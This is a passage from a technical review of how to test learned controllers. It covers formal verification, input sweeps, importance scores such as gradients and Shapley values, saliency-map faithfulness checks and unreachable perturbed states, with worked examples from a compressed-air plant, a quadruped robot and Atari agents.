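One of the three controllers, Aurora, adjusts how fast a computer sends data. Its nine inputs are three measurements from each of the last three steps. If a larger share of the packets arrives, Aurora should not switch from clearly speeding up to clearly slowing down. Zangooei and colleagues proved that a rise of up to 0.01 in the share could never cause this switch as long as every input stayed within 70% of its range. When they allowed the full ranges, they found a counterexample. The smaller region makes up only about 4% of the full one, because it covers 70% of the range of each of nine inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Two of the three solvers gave no answer for the full region within ten minutes, and a tester with only those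 two might have mistaken the timeouts for a pass.

Verification can also find faults that single-input sweeps are not designed to find. Another of their controllers divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. Its inputs run from 0 to 1, and in a lightly loaded state, changing them by at most 0.001 raised its allocation from 3 units of capacity to 29. The solver could shift all the inputs together, so moving any one of them alone might have left the allocation unchanged.

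However, a proof covers only the stated condition. For Pensieve, a controller that picks one of six quality levels for streaming video, the solver looked for drops of three or more levels when the measured network speed rose by up to 0.01. A policy that dropped two levels at one speed and another two at a much higher speed would pass, despite ending four levels lower. A sweep scored by D would detect the drop because D compares readings that are far apart.

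A proof or a sweep applies only to the weights it was run on, so both have to be repeated whenever the weights change. Some of the properties that Zangooei and colleagues had proved for Pensieve failed after further training.

### The compressed-air plant

Bezold and colleagues used a sampled sweep on a policy that controls a tool factory's compressed-air supply. The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. Tanks and pipes together hold about 5 cubic metres. For about two weeks, instruments recorded the pressure, air temperature, total flow, and each compressor's flow and power every five seconds. Bezold and colleagues used these measurements to set up a simulator and trained the policy entirely inside it.

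At each step, the simulator updates the tank pressure p by

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + p(t)·ΔV/V,

where V is the storage volume and ΔV is the volume supplied minus the volume consumed. If the factory uses 0.05 cubic metres more than the compressors supply during a step, a pressure of 8 bar falls by 1%, or 0.08 bar.

The reward is the negative sum of three terms: the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value, and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. As printed, it includes no penalty for low pressure. A policy that left every compressor off would use no electricity and would soon incur no penalties, so it would score best. The trained policy does run the compressors. The simulator may have enforced a lower limit through the permissible pressure range in its parameters, but the paper doesn't explain the mechanism.

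Bezold and colleagues tried two training algorithms. Soft actor-critic failed to converge reliably even after some tuning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can shift the policy, learned much faster, so they used it from then on. The network has two layers of 128 units and a recurrent memory. They trained it in four configurations: one variable-speed compressor with a demand forecast for the next step, and all three compressors with forecasts for one, three or five steps (five steps is 25 seconds).

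On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed controller. It did so by keeping the average pressure lower, and it stayed below the 8 bar limit. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one day, and the policy ran only in simulation, so an error of a few percent in the modelled power consumption could account for the whole saving.

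Bezold and colleagues varied the forecast from zero to three times the maximum flow of the largest compressor. They repeated this at fixed pressures of 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 bar. At each point they combined the pressure, the forecast and the compressors' present levels into a state, gave it to the policy and recorded the output.

With one compressor, the output rose smoothly with the forecast and never fell. With three, it rose in steps. Bezold and colleagues interpret the steps as the policy starting more compressors when demand crosses thresholds, much as ordinary compressor scheduling does. They conclude that the policy has learned a physically plausible strategy.

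### What the curves support

The sweep shows, as the energy figure could not, that the output depends on the forecast at the tested settings and moves in the right direction at the lower pressures. A policy that reacted only to pressure would have produced flat lines.

The steps are weaker evidence of good scheduling, because a badly trained policy could produce them too. The fixed-speed compressor can only be off or on, so the plant's output jumps whenever the policy's command for it crosses the switching point. The positions of the steps would distinguish good scheduling from bad. If each machine can deliver 1 unit of air, the second should start at a forecast near 1, not at 0.3 or 2.5.

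The result also depends on which output the tester plots. Suppose one variable-speed compressor meets a demand of 0.9 units alone. At a demand of 1.3, a sensible controller might switch on a fixed-speed compressor that supplies 1 unit and turn the variable-speed one down to 0.3. Total output rises with demand, as it should, but the variable-speed compressor's load falls by two thirds, so a monotonicity check on that compressor alone would wrongly flag a fault.

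The sweep covers different operating conditions in each configuration. With a single compressor, two thirds of the range exceeds the machine's capacity, so most of the sweep tests saturation. With three machines of the same power rating, and presumably similar flow, the range ends at about the plant's total capacity. The sweep therefore shows little about how the three-compressor policies respond to excess demand, although Bezold and colleagues describe it as extending to "strongly over-demanded scenarios".

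They judged the curves by eye, without a stated pass criterion. The simulator's pressure equation would have allowed a much more definite expectation. Suppose the controller aims to return the pressure to a target p* within one step. For a forecast demand v, it must then supply

q = v + (V/Δt)·(p*/p − 1),

or nothing if q comes out negative. With 5 cubic metres of storage and five-second steps, V/Δt is 1 cubic metre per second. If the target is 7.9 bar, the supply should equal the forecast at a pressure of 7.9. At 8.3 bar, the compressors should stay off until the forecast exceeds 0.048 cubic metres per second, and then follow it one for one. A more patient controller would give curves of another shape. Still, at any given forecast, a higher pressure should never call for more air, so no curve should cross above the curve for a lower pressure.

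The pressure equation is correct only if the flows measure air at tank pressure, but compressor makers usually quote the volume of air drawn in at atmospheric pressure. If the flows are measured the makers' way, a tank at 8.3 bar holds enough air above the 7.9 bar target to cover a demand of 0.4 cubic metres per second for a full step. The plotted forecasts reach only about 0.14, so the compressors should then stay off throughout the sweep at 8.3 bar. Looking at the plots would not reveal this problem, because a rising curve and a flat one can both look plausible at that pressure. The tester has to settle which convention applies before counting either curve as a fault.

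The choice of pressures limits the result further. Four of the five are at or above the 8 bar limit, where the policy's main task is to bring the pressure down. Only 7.9 bar represents normal operation, and none of the five is close to the lower limit, where a wrong response would leave the factory's machines short of air. The printed reward also gives no guidance near that lower limit. Bezold and colleagues' separate rankings of the inputs put pressure first, so the most useful addition would be a sweep of pressure itself, from the lower limit upwards.

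Their description also leaves out several of the values they held fixed. They include the compressors' present levels in each state but give no numbers for them, and they don't report the contents of the network's recurrent memory. For the longer forecasts, they don't say whether they changed all the forecast values together or only the first. This matters because demand that stays high for 25 seconds may justify starting another compressor, while a five-second spike may not. Without these details, nobody else can reproduce the curves, which might look different if, say, the fixed-speed compressor were already running.

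A formal proof would be hard to obtain for this policy. Standard recurrent memories use smoothly curved functions, so the exact piecewise-linear method does not apply, and many solvers cannot handle these functions. Aurora's original network had the same problem, so Zangooei and colleagues had to analyse a version retrained with ReLUs. A denser, better documented sweep is the more practical improvement.

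| Item | Reported for the compressed-air sweep | What a stricter version would record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Range from zero to three times the largest compressor's flow | Number and spacing of test values, and how the later forecast values move |
| Pressure | Five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar | Values from the lower limit to above the upper one |
| Compressor levels | Part of the state, without values | Every level used, with the fixed-speed machine both off and on |
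| Recurrent memory | Not given | The memory's starting value, or the sequence of inputs that produced it |
| Output | One output level per curve | Each compressor's command and the total flow |
| Expected response | Judged by eye | Inequalities with tolerances, written before the test |
| Result | Plots and a description | The largest violation for every setting, including the settings that passed |

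*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) provides a precedent for this kind of record. It treats the controller's memory as an input, perturbs 252 recorded states and retains every planned outcome.

The extra computation is small. Suppose a tester uses 141 forecasts, nine pressures, three loads for each variable-speed compressor, both states of the fixed-speed one and two starting memories. That makes 45,684 evaluations, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds for a network of this size. The tester can then add points wherever neighbouring results differ sharply, to locate each jump and compare it with the expected threshold. The tester should also repeat the sweep on several policies trained from different random starting weights. If the thresholds differ greatly between policies while the energy use stays the same, the reward did little to determine them,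 and the engineer should not infer a scheduling strategy from any one set of curves.

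## Turning responses into importance scores

Sweeping each input once for a policy with 64 inputs and 12 outputs produces 768 curves, more than anyone will read. Engineers therefore often condense the responses to each input into an importance score, a single number for how much the policy relies on that input across many states. They can then rank the inputs and check whether, say, a compressor controller depends mainly on tank pressure.

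To compute an importance score, one changes an input, records how much the controller's action changes, and averages that change over states. Different ways of changing the input can rank the same inputs differently. The averaging usually discards the sign of the response, which is the first thing an engineer would want to check.

### Five scores for one policy

Let v be the forecast demand for compressed air and p the amount by which the tank pressure exceeds its target, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A very simple policy sets the compressor load to

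π = max(0, v − p).

In the state v = 0.8, p = 0.5, the load is 0.3.

The gradient ∂π/∂xⱼ is the slope of the action with respect to input xⱼ, that is, the change per unit for a very small step. The mean absolute gradient averages its size over N states s₁ to s_N:

Gⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |∂π(sᵢ)/∂xⱼ|.

In the example, the slopes are +1 for the forecast and −1 for the pressure, so the two inputs get the same importance score. A faulty policy that raised the load with pressure at the same rate would also get that score. The gradient also misses the effects of larger changes. At v = 0.4 and p = 0.5, both slopes are zero, although a forecast of 0.8 would start the compressor.

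Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline b, which is supposed to represent the absence of information, to the actual state s:

IGⱼ(s) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂π(b + α(s − b))/∂xⱼ dα.

With a baseline of zero, the forecast scores 0.8 and the pressure scores −0.5. The scores add up to 0.3, the difference between the load at s and the load at b. They are signed, but many users take absolute values before averaging over states. The scores also depend on the baseline, since an input that equals its baseline value scores zero however strongly the policy responds to it.

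Substitution by a fixed value c is simpler:

Dⱼ(s) = π(s) − π(s with xⱼ = c).

If c is zero, the forecast gets a score of 0.3, because the load falls from 0.3 to zero. The pressure gets −0.5, because the load would rise to 0.8 without it. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a version called feature pruning, which sets all of an input's outgoing weights to zero and measures, for example, how far the patients' modelled probability of survival drops. This has the same effect as always feeding the network a zero for that input, which is not necessarily a neutral value. For example, if the scaled pressure is zero at the target, the pruned policy acts as though the pressure were always on target.

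Permutation importance takes the replacement values from the data. It shuffles one input's values among the recorded states and leaves the other inputs alone:

Pⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |π(sᵢ) − π(sᵢ with xⱼ from another state)|.

Suppose the log contains one more state, v = 0.6 and p = 0.1, where the load is 0.5. Swapping the two forecasts changes each load by 0.2, and swapping the two pressures changes each by 0.4. The pressure scores higher only because it varied more in this log. Shuffling correlated inputs is also a problem because it can combine values that never occur together.

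Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with every input at a background value and switch the inputs, one by one, to their actual values in s. Each input's contribution is the change in the action when its turn comes. Since that depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φⱼ(s) = Σ |S|!(|F| − |S| − 1)!/|F|! · [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)].

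Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain j. The term f(S) is the average action when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest come from the background states. If zero is the only background state, setting the forecast to its actual value first adds 0.8 to the action, and setting the pressure then subtracts 0.5. Setting the pressure first changes nothing, because the load is already zero, and setting the forecast then adds 0.3. Averaged over the two orders, the forecast contributes 0.55 and the pressure −0.25.

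| Score | Change to the input | Forecast | Pressure | Lost in the usual average, besides the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small step | +1 | −1 | Responses to larger changes |
| Integrated gradients | A straight path from the baseline | +0.8 | −0.5 | Where on the path the action changed |
| Fixed value | Replacement by zero | +0.3 | −0.5 | Responses to any other value |
| Permutation | Replacement from another state | 0.2 | 0.4 | Which states responded |
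| Shapley value | Replacement in every order | +0.55 | −0.25 | How inputs acted together |

For the same policy, the forecast ranks first under two scores, the pressure ranks first under two others, and the two tie under the gradient. The calculations are all correct, but a ranking means little unless the reader knows which perturbation was used to produce it.

It is better to average the positive and negative slopes separately than to average all the signed slopes together, because opposite responses would cancel out in a single average. For an input that should never raise the load, the positive average should be zero within a stated tolerance. A larger value would contradict the expected response.

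### How units reverse a ranking

A gradient is a change per unit, so it depends on the choice of unit. The cart-pole controller from the discussion of expected responses pushes the cart with the force

F = 1.6x + 3.2v + 36.6θ + 11.2ω,

where the cart's position x and velocity v are in metres and metres per second, and the pole's lean θ and its rate of change ω are in radians and radians per second. The gradients are simply the four gains. They put the lean first, then its rate of change, the velocity and the position.

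If the controller receives the same angles in degrees, the gains for θ and ω become 0.64 and 0.20. The cart moves exactly as before, but the ranking by gain is now velocity, position, lean and the lean's rate of change.

Multiplying each gradient by a typical variation of its input removes the input's unit. If the cart usually strays 0.2 metres from the centre and the pole leans by 2 degrees, the position accounts for 0.32 newtons and the lean for 1.28, whether the lean is measured in radians or degrees. But the typical variation depends on the controller. A better controller keeps the pole closer to upright, which lowers the lean's score even though the policy relies on it just as much. The range over which the tester has stated an expected response is a safer choice.

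A controller may need an input that has a low score. In metres and radians, the gain on the cart's position is 3% of the summed gains. If that gain were zero, the pole would stay up, but the cart would come to rest wherever the last disturbance left it.

### The compressed-air rankings

Besides sweeping the forecast, Bezold and colleagues scored the inputs of their compressor policies using gradients and Shapley values. They generated 800 random states for the gradients, and drew 1,024 random background states and 120 test states for the Shapley values. Pressure ranked first under both scores in all four configurations. The first forecast usually ranked second, while later forecasts and the compressor levels scored lower.

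They report a Shapley value of 0.374 for pressure with one compressor and explain that pressure increases the output by that amount. The figure appears to be an average of absolute values, in which case pressure moves the output by 0.374 on average, up or down. Their scatter plots, made for three compressors and a one-step forecast, keep the sign. In these plots, low pressure pushes the output up and high pressure pushes it down, roughly along a straight line, as it should. They also tracked the Shapley values while the pressure followed a wave at constant demand, and the values for pressure stayed positive throughout. This is consistent with the scatter plots only if the pressure in the wave never rose much above the background average.

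The agreement between the two rankings is some evidence that pressure and forecasts govern the policy. Bezold and colleagues regard this evidence as robust, but both scores use randomly generated states and the same scaled inputs, so they can share the same errors.

With one compressor, the gradient score seems to conflict with the sweep. In the sweep, the load rose smoothly with the forecast, but the forecast's gradient score was minimal, only slightly higher than the score for the compressor's own level. Bezold and colleagues concluded from the score that the policy is mainly reactive and tracks the pressure.

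Scaling could explain the difference. The ideal one-step controller derived from the simulator's pressure equation follows the forecast one for one and corrects any pressure error within five seconds. Near its target of 7.9 bar, it reduces the supply by about 0.13 cubic metres per second for each extra bar. The largest compressor delivers roughly 0.047 cubic metres per second, a third of the highest forecast in the plots. If supply and forecast are expressed as fractions of that capacity, the gradient is 1 for the forecast and 2.7 per bar for the pressure. If pressure is also expressed as a fraction of its target, one unit equals 7.9 bar and the pressure's gradient becomes 21. The forecast would then make up less than 5% of the sum of the two gradients, even though the controller follows it exactly.

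Bezold and colleagues report that the scaled pressure ranges from about −0.3 to 0.3 but do not give a conversion to bar, so we cannot tell which case applies. Both of their results may well be correct, but the conclusion that the policy is mainly reactive does not follow from the gradients.

They could have checked this with the curves they already had. If a curve never falls, its average slope is the total rise divided by the width of the range, so the rise in each plotted curve gives the average gradient for the forecast at that pressure after a unit conversion.

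The curves for three compressors cause a different problem because they rise in steps. Suppose the load rises by half its range within a stretch that covers 0.1% of the forecasts. There is a 45% chance (0.999⁸⁰⁰) that 800 random states all miss that stretch, in which case the step adds nothing to the score. If one state falls inside, the steep slope there adds about 0.6.

The Shapley and gradient rankings disagree more seriously for the policy with three compressors and a three-step forecast. The Shapley ranking placed "compressor level 1" above the first forecast, while the gradient ranking placed the first forecast above all three levels. Bezold and colleagues also scored an agent in this configuration after only five training iterations, and compressor level 1 ranked first, even ahead of pressure. They take this to show that attributions mean little until a policy has learned something.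 That is fair, but the same input also ranked unexpectedly high in the trained agent. The trained policy may have kept part of an arbitrary initial dependence because doing so lowered its reward only slightly.

The difference may have less worrying explanations. The reward penalises frequent switching of the fixed-speed compressor, so it makes sense for a policy to respond to whether that compressor is on. If level 1 belongs to it, a high score would be a good sign, and the low scores of the levels elsewhere would need explaining. The calculation could also produce the difference, because the Shapley values describe the sum of all the compressor commands. If a higher forecast raises one command by 0.6 and lowers another by 0.5, the sum changes by only 0.1, and the forecast looks unimportant. Chance may also contribute, since an average over 120 states has a standard error of about 9% of the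 standard deviation, enough to swap the ranking of two inputs with similar scores.

A tester could decide between these explanations by sweeping level 1, plotting each command separately and repeating the sweep on the network's starting weights. If the curves before and after training look much alike, that would suggest the response is left over from initialisation. A sharp change where the fixed-speed machine switches on would suggest a learned rule.

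### Choosing sensors for a four-legged robot

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used importance scores to decide which sensors a walking robot could do without. They trained policies for a simulated A1, a robot the size of a small dog, to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. The policies received 64 numbers in nine groups: joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions, foot contacts, the direction of gravity, and the body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity.

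Yu and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, approximating the integral with 25 steps. For each input they added up the absolute values over the 12 joint commands, which gives a score G for each moment. They then subtracted the overall average ε and set anything below it to zero:

S = max(0, G − ε).

After rescaling, S was summed over the whole motion and averaged within each group, and each group's average was expressed as a share of the total. Joint positions, gravity, linear velocity and angular velocity together accounted for about 80%. Foot positions, foot contacts, body position, joint torques and joint velocities made up the rest.

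The ranking was stable across up to twelve policies per gait, on flat and uneven ground, and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 hertz. Using the largest score over time instead of the average changed the order only within the top four groups.

The 80% figure is harder to interpret because several steps of the calculation affect it. Subtracting the average score and setting negative results to zero exaggerates the lead of the top inputs. For example, scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the first two inputs go from 70% of the total to 100%. Averaging within groups favours small groups. Three inputs with an average of 0.2 outrank twelve with an average of 0.1, although the twelve have twice the sum. The baseline of zero raises the scores of knee angles, because the robot's knees move only between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees and are always far from zero.

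For trotting and bounding, the policies also received a clock signal that marks the phase of the stride. Yu and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it is not sensory feedback. When they scored it, its share was 28% for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any group of sensors. This reliance is legitimate because the robot could not learn a rhythmic gait without the signal, but the ranking omits the largest single influence on both gaits.

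Averaging scores over the motion also hides when an input matters. Gravity scored highest while the robot rolled over to get up, and joint positions scored highest once it was standing. During trotting and bounding, the highest-scoring input alternated between joint positions and linear velocity within every stride.

To validate the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained new policies on only the top two to four groups for each skill. They compared these with the full-input policies on five measures, including speed, body height and joint torque, and averaged the ratios. They also trained policies on only the five low-ranked groups.

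| Skill | Top groups used | Performance relative to all inputs | Policies trained on the five low-ranked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity | 94.7% | Similar performance from the selected policy, but training succeeded much less often |
| Trotting | The same plus linear velocity | 99.1% | 11.7% of the forward velocity |
| Bounding | The same plus angular velocity | 93.7% | 5.9% of the forward velocity |

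For trotting and bounding, the result supports the choice of sensors. The policies with low-ranked inputs hardly moved forward. Their heading accuracy was 57.3%, but a robot moving at right angles to its intended course scores 50% on that measure. For getting up, the supposedly essential input groups made the skill easier to learn, but a policy that used none of them did about as well as the others.

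The correlations that Yu and colleagues measured help to explain this. In the policy for getting up, the top groups correlated to varying degrees with all the dismissed groups. Some of this correlation arises because the robot computes its foot positions from its joint angles. Yu and colleagues see the correlations as an advantage because one sensor can then stand in for several.

The comparison is flawed because the policies with fewer inputs also started training from hand-picked poses, while the full-input policies started from random ones. Yu and colleagues plotted learning curves for the reduced inputs with random poses, but the three percentages reflect both changes. The average also hides some differences. For example, the robot took 1.84 seconds to get up from its back with the reduced inputs and 1.48 seconds with all of them.

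More fundamentally, retraining produces a different policy. If the new policy succeeds, the chosen inputs are enough for the task, which is what a robot designer wants to know, but the original policy may not have relied on them. To check whether it did, one would have to disturb the original policy's low-ranked inputs and see whether its joint commands stay the same.

### Whether the scores are faithful

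*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that also suits controllers. A set of scores is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs like those the interventions produce. Scores can sum to the change in output without being faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to produce this sum pass a test of it trivially. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both such methods.

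Much of the evidence comes from video games, where researchers display importance scores as heat maps over the screen, called saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on such maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three popular kinds of saliency map, made by computing gradients, blurring small regions, or masking whole objects. They ran these tests on versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar whose internal state they could edit.

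In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, the agent digs a tunnel through the bricks and aims at it, and the maps did highlight the area around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less prominent in the maps when it moved left and more prominent when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle with it did not restore the maps' original pattern. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. It doesn't show that the maps were wrong, because a policy that responds to tunnels only on the right would produce the same maps.

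In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the display at intervals, filled it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the prominence of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in prominence ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was significant for only one intervention. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, which a good player doesn't need, but they didn't show which changes to the display would harm the agent's play.

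The third test checked whether enemies in Amidar became more prominent as they approached the player, as they had seemed to. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and prominence was near zero for all five, ranging from −0.063 to 0.039. They recommend using saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation. For a controller, that would mean using the scores to decide which inputs to sweep first.

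In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps throughout. For integrated gradients, the signed ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar.

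A linear policy f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why. Its gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂, so randomising the weights changes them completely. Its integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which also depend on the inputs. If x₁ is a knee angle of 1.5 radians and x₂ is a sideways velocity of 0.1 metres per second, drawing both weights at random from the same normal distribution gives the knee angle the larger absolute score 96% of the time. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that attributions for image classifiers reflect how prominent a feature is in the input, not how useful it is for the task.

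Yu and colleagues used absolute integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the variant whose scores stayed partly the same when the network's weights were randomised. Their ranking of a robot's sensors may not have the same weakness, because sensor readings differ from images. But they compared rankings across gaits, terrains and trained policies, and a bias from the size of the inputs would affect all of these rankings. Scoring a few networks with random weights would have revealed such a bias with almost no extra work.

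The compressor agent trained for five iterations is a rough version of this check. Pressure did not rank first for that agent, so its top rank in the trained policy is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

Passing the check is still weak evidence. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, and that plain and guided backpropagation both pass a modified version of it.

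*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied both randomisation and deletion to learned policies that plan delivery routes. Disturbing only the stop with the highest score changed the policy's decision in 47% to 52% of steps. In one network design, the rate was 47% with trained weights and 27% with random ones; in another, it was 49% and 12%. Since more than a quarter of decisions can change even with random weights, a deletion rate needs this comparison before it counts as evidence. Gradients, integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT, performed almost equally well in the deletion test but emphasised different kinds of input, so an engineer could use good deletion results to support different explanations of the same policy.

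The evidence that importance scores get the sign right is weaker. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The size of the Shapley values correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28, depending on which model the scores explained. For direction, the correlation in the simpler, linear case was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This result comes from a language model rather than a compressor controller, but it is a good reason to take the sign from a sweep.

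Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a saliency profile alone cannot show that a policy uses an input, so they follow the profile through training, compare it under controlled conditions, recompute it with other saliency methods and test the agent's behaviour. These checks make a wrong interpretation less likely, although the methods can still all be wrong at once.

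The most direct test would apply the scores to policies whose reliance on each variable is already known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that explanations of reinforcement-learning agents still lack such a ground truth. They note that one influential saliency method for Atari agents was verified only in an experiment where the researchers had planted the decisive feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and matched the original emulator exactly on 64 games. Every step from joystick to screen is therefore known, but the mechanism of an agent playing on the console is not. So far they have studied the gradients only qualitatively.

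A tester can build a small test of this kind for a controller by training a network to copy the cart-pole controller, with a fifth input added that has no effect on the force. All the inputs must vary independently in the training states. If the fifth input moved with the cart's position, the network could use either one, and the tester would no longer know which scores were correct. A sound gradient score should be close to the gains 1.6, 3.2, 36.6 and 11.2 for the first four inputs and near zero for the fifth.

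## Perturbations that create impossible states

In a running plant, the inputs rarely vary independently. When a factory suddenly draws more compressed air, the tank pressure falls and the compressors speed up within seconds. A sweep or a shuffle changes one channel and leaves the rest alone, which can produce a combination of values that never occurs in the plant. The policy still returns an action, because a network accepts any numbers. But its actions in such a state were never corrected during training, so it is extrapolating from states that may be quite different.

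A wrong action in a perturbation test is a fault if the tested state is reachable, meaning that the physical system can produce that combination of input values in operation. If the state is unreachable, the controller may never take that action in practice. An importance score averaged over many unreachable states may reflect how the network extrapolates more than how it controls the plant.

### How far out a single shift lands

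Take two inputs that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among the moments when the second input equals x₂, the first has

mean ρx₂ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.99, this conditional standard deviation is √0.0199, or about 0.141. Suppose a tester holds the second input at its mean of 0 and raises the first by one standard deviation, to 1. The first input exceeds 1 about one time in six overall, but when the second input is 0, a value of 1 is 1/0.141 ≈ 7.1 conditional standard deviations above the first input's conditional mean of 0. A normal variable is that far above its mean less than once in a trillion draws. Checking that each input stays within its own recorded range would not reveal the problem.

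Shuffling is worse because it replaces the first input with a random value, regardless of the second input. The difference between the shuffled value and its conditional mean given the second input has a variance of 1 + ρ², compared with 1 − ρ² in the original data.

| Correlation | Conditional standard deviation | Where a shift of 1 lands, in conditional standard deviations | Shuffled states more than 2 conditional standard deviations out |
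|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 84% |

For more than two inputs, the tester can compute the Mahalanobis distance of each planned state s,

d(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)],

where m holds the average of each input and C is the covariance matrix of the recorded states. In the example with ρ = 0.99, the shifted state (1, 0) has a distance of 7.1, while (1, 1), in which both inputs move together, has a distance of only 1.0. A planned state much further out than nearly all the recorded ones deserves suspicion. The formula only detects departures from straight-line relations, so for a compressor that is either on or off it is better to look for the nearest recorded state. The records should come from training as well as from operation. Early in reinforcement learning the policy acts almost at random, and it visits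 many states that the finished policy avoids.

### What the tank can sustain

Bezold and colleagues describe the inputs of their perturbation test as hand-crafted, often extreme, and absent from the training data. Such inputs are acceptable in a sanity check, but the test does not show which of the swept states the plant can reach and which can last. Their pressure equation, in which the pressure changes at each step in proportion to the net volume of air added, allows a rough answer.

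Suppose the tank is at 8 bar, the factory draws 0.10 cubic metres per second, and all the compressors are off for one five-second step. The factory takes 0.5 cubic metres, a tenth of the 5-cubic-metre storage volume, so the equation gives a fall of 0.8 bar, to 7.2 bar. If the flow is free air, however, measured at atmospheric pressure, removing 0.5 cubic metres lowers the pressure by only a tenth of an atmosphere, or about 0.1 bar.

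The sweep covered pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. According to the equation, a tank that starts at 8.3 bar under these conditions falls below 7.9 bar in a single step. With free air, it takes about four steps, or 20 seconds, to fall to 7.9 bar. In either case, high pressure with high demand and idle compressors occurs whenever demand jumps after a quiet spell, but it can't last. It is therefore reasonable to test how the policy responds at that moment, but not to feed it the same combination for a minute, because that would fill its recurrent memory with a history that no tank could produce.

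A state can persist only if supply equals demand. Three compressors of similar size could supply about 0.14 cubic metres per second, so every forecast in the three-compressor sweeps could persist at any of the five pressures, provided the unreported compressor levels added up to the demand. One compressor can supply at most about 0.047, so the plant can pass through but not remain in two thirds of the states in the one-compressor sweep. At a demand of 0.10, for example, the shortfall is 0.053, and the pressure drops by 0.42 bar per step according to the equation, or by 0.05 bar with free air.

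The compressors' power rating helps to decide between the two readings. Compressing air to a pressure p takes a power of at least p·Q·ln(p/p₀), where Q is the flow measured at that pressure and p₀ is atmospheric pressure. If 0.047 cubic metres per second were the flow at 8 bar, a compressor would need at least 78 kilowatts, but each one is rated at 30. If it were the flow of free air, the minimum would be about 10 kilowatts, which leaves room for ordinary losses. The flows are therefore very probably free air, and the real pressure would change about an eighth as fast as the equation implies. The paper mentions a "scaled" consumer demand without explaining the scaling, so the simulator may convert the flows first.

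Bezold and colleagues also computed Shapley values over time while demand rose and fell at constant pressure. They present this as a way to connect the values with closed-loop behaviour. In a real closed loop, though, the pressure would stay constant only if the compressors matched the demand at every step, and a policy with a five-second step could not guarantee that.

### What extrapolation does to a score

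To measure the damage, one needs a case in which the right answer is known. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, simulated data from the formula

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε,

where every input varies evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the inputs are independent except x₁ and x₂, which they linked with a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. They fitted three kinds of model to 2,000 observations: a linear regression, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then shuffled each input in turn, measured how much the prediction error grew, and ranked the ten inputs. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

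With no correlation, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient as x₁ and x₂, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear model still ranked them correctly. Shuffling correlated inputs therefore causes errors with flexible models, but not with a model that happens to extrapolate correctly, as the linear model does here.

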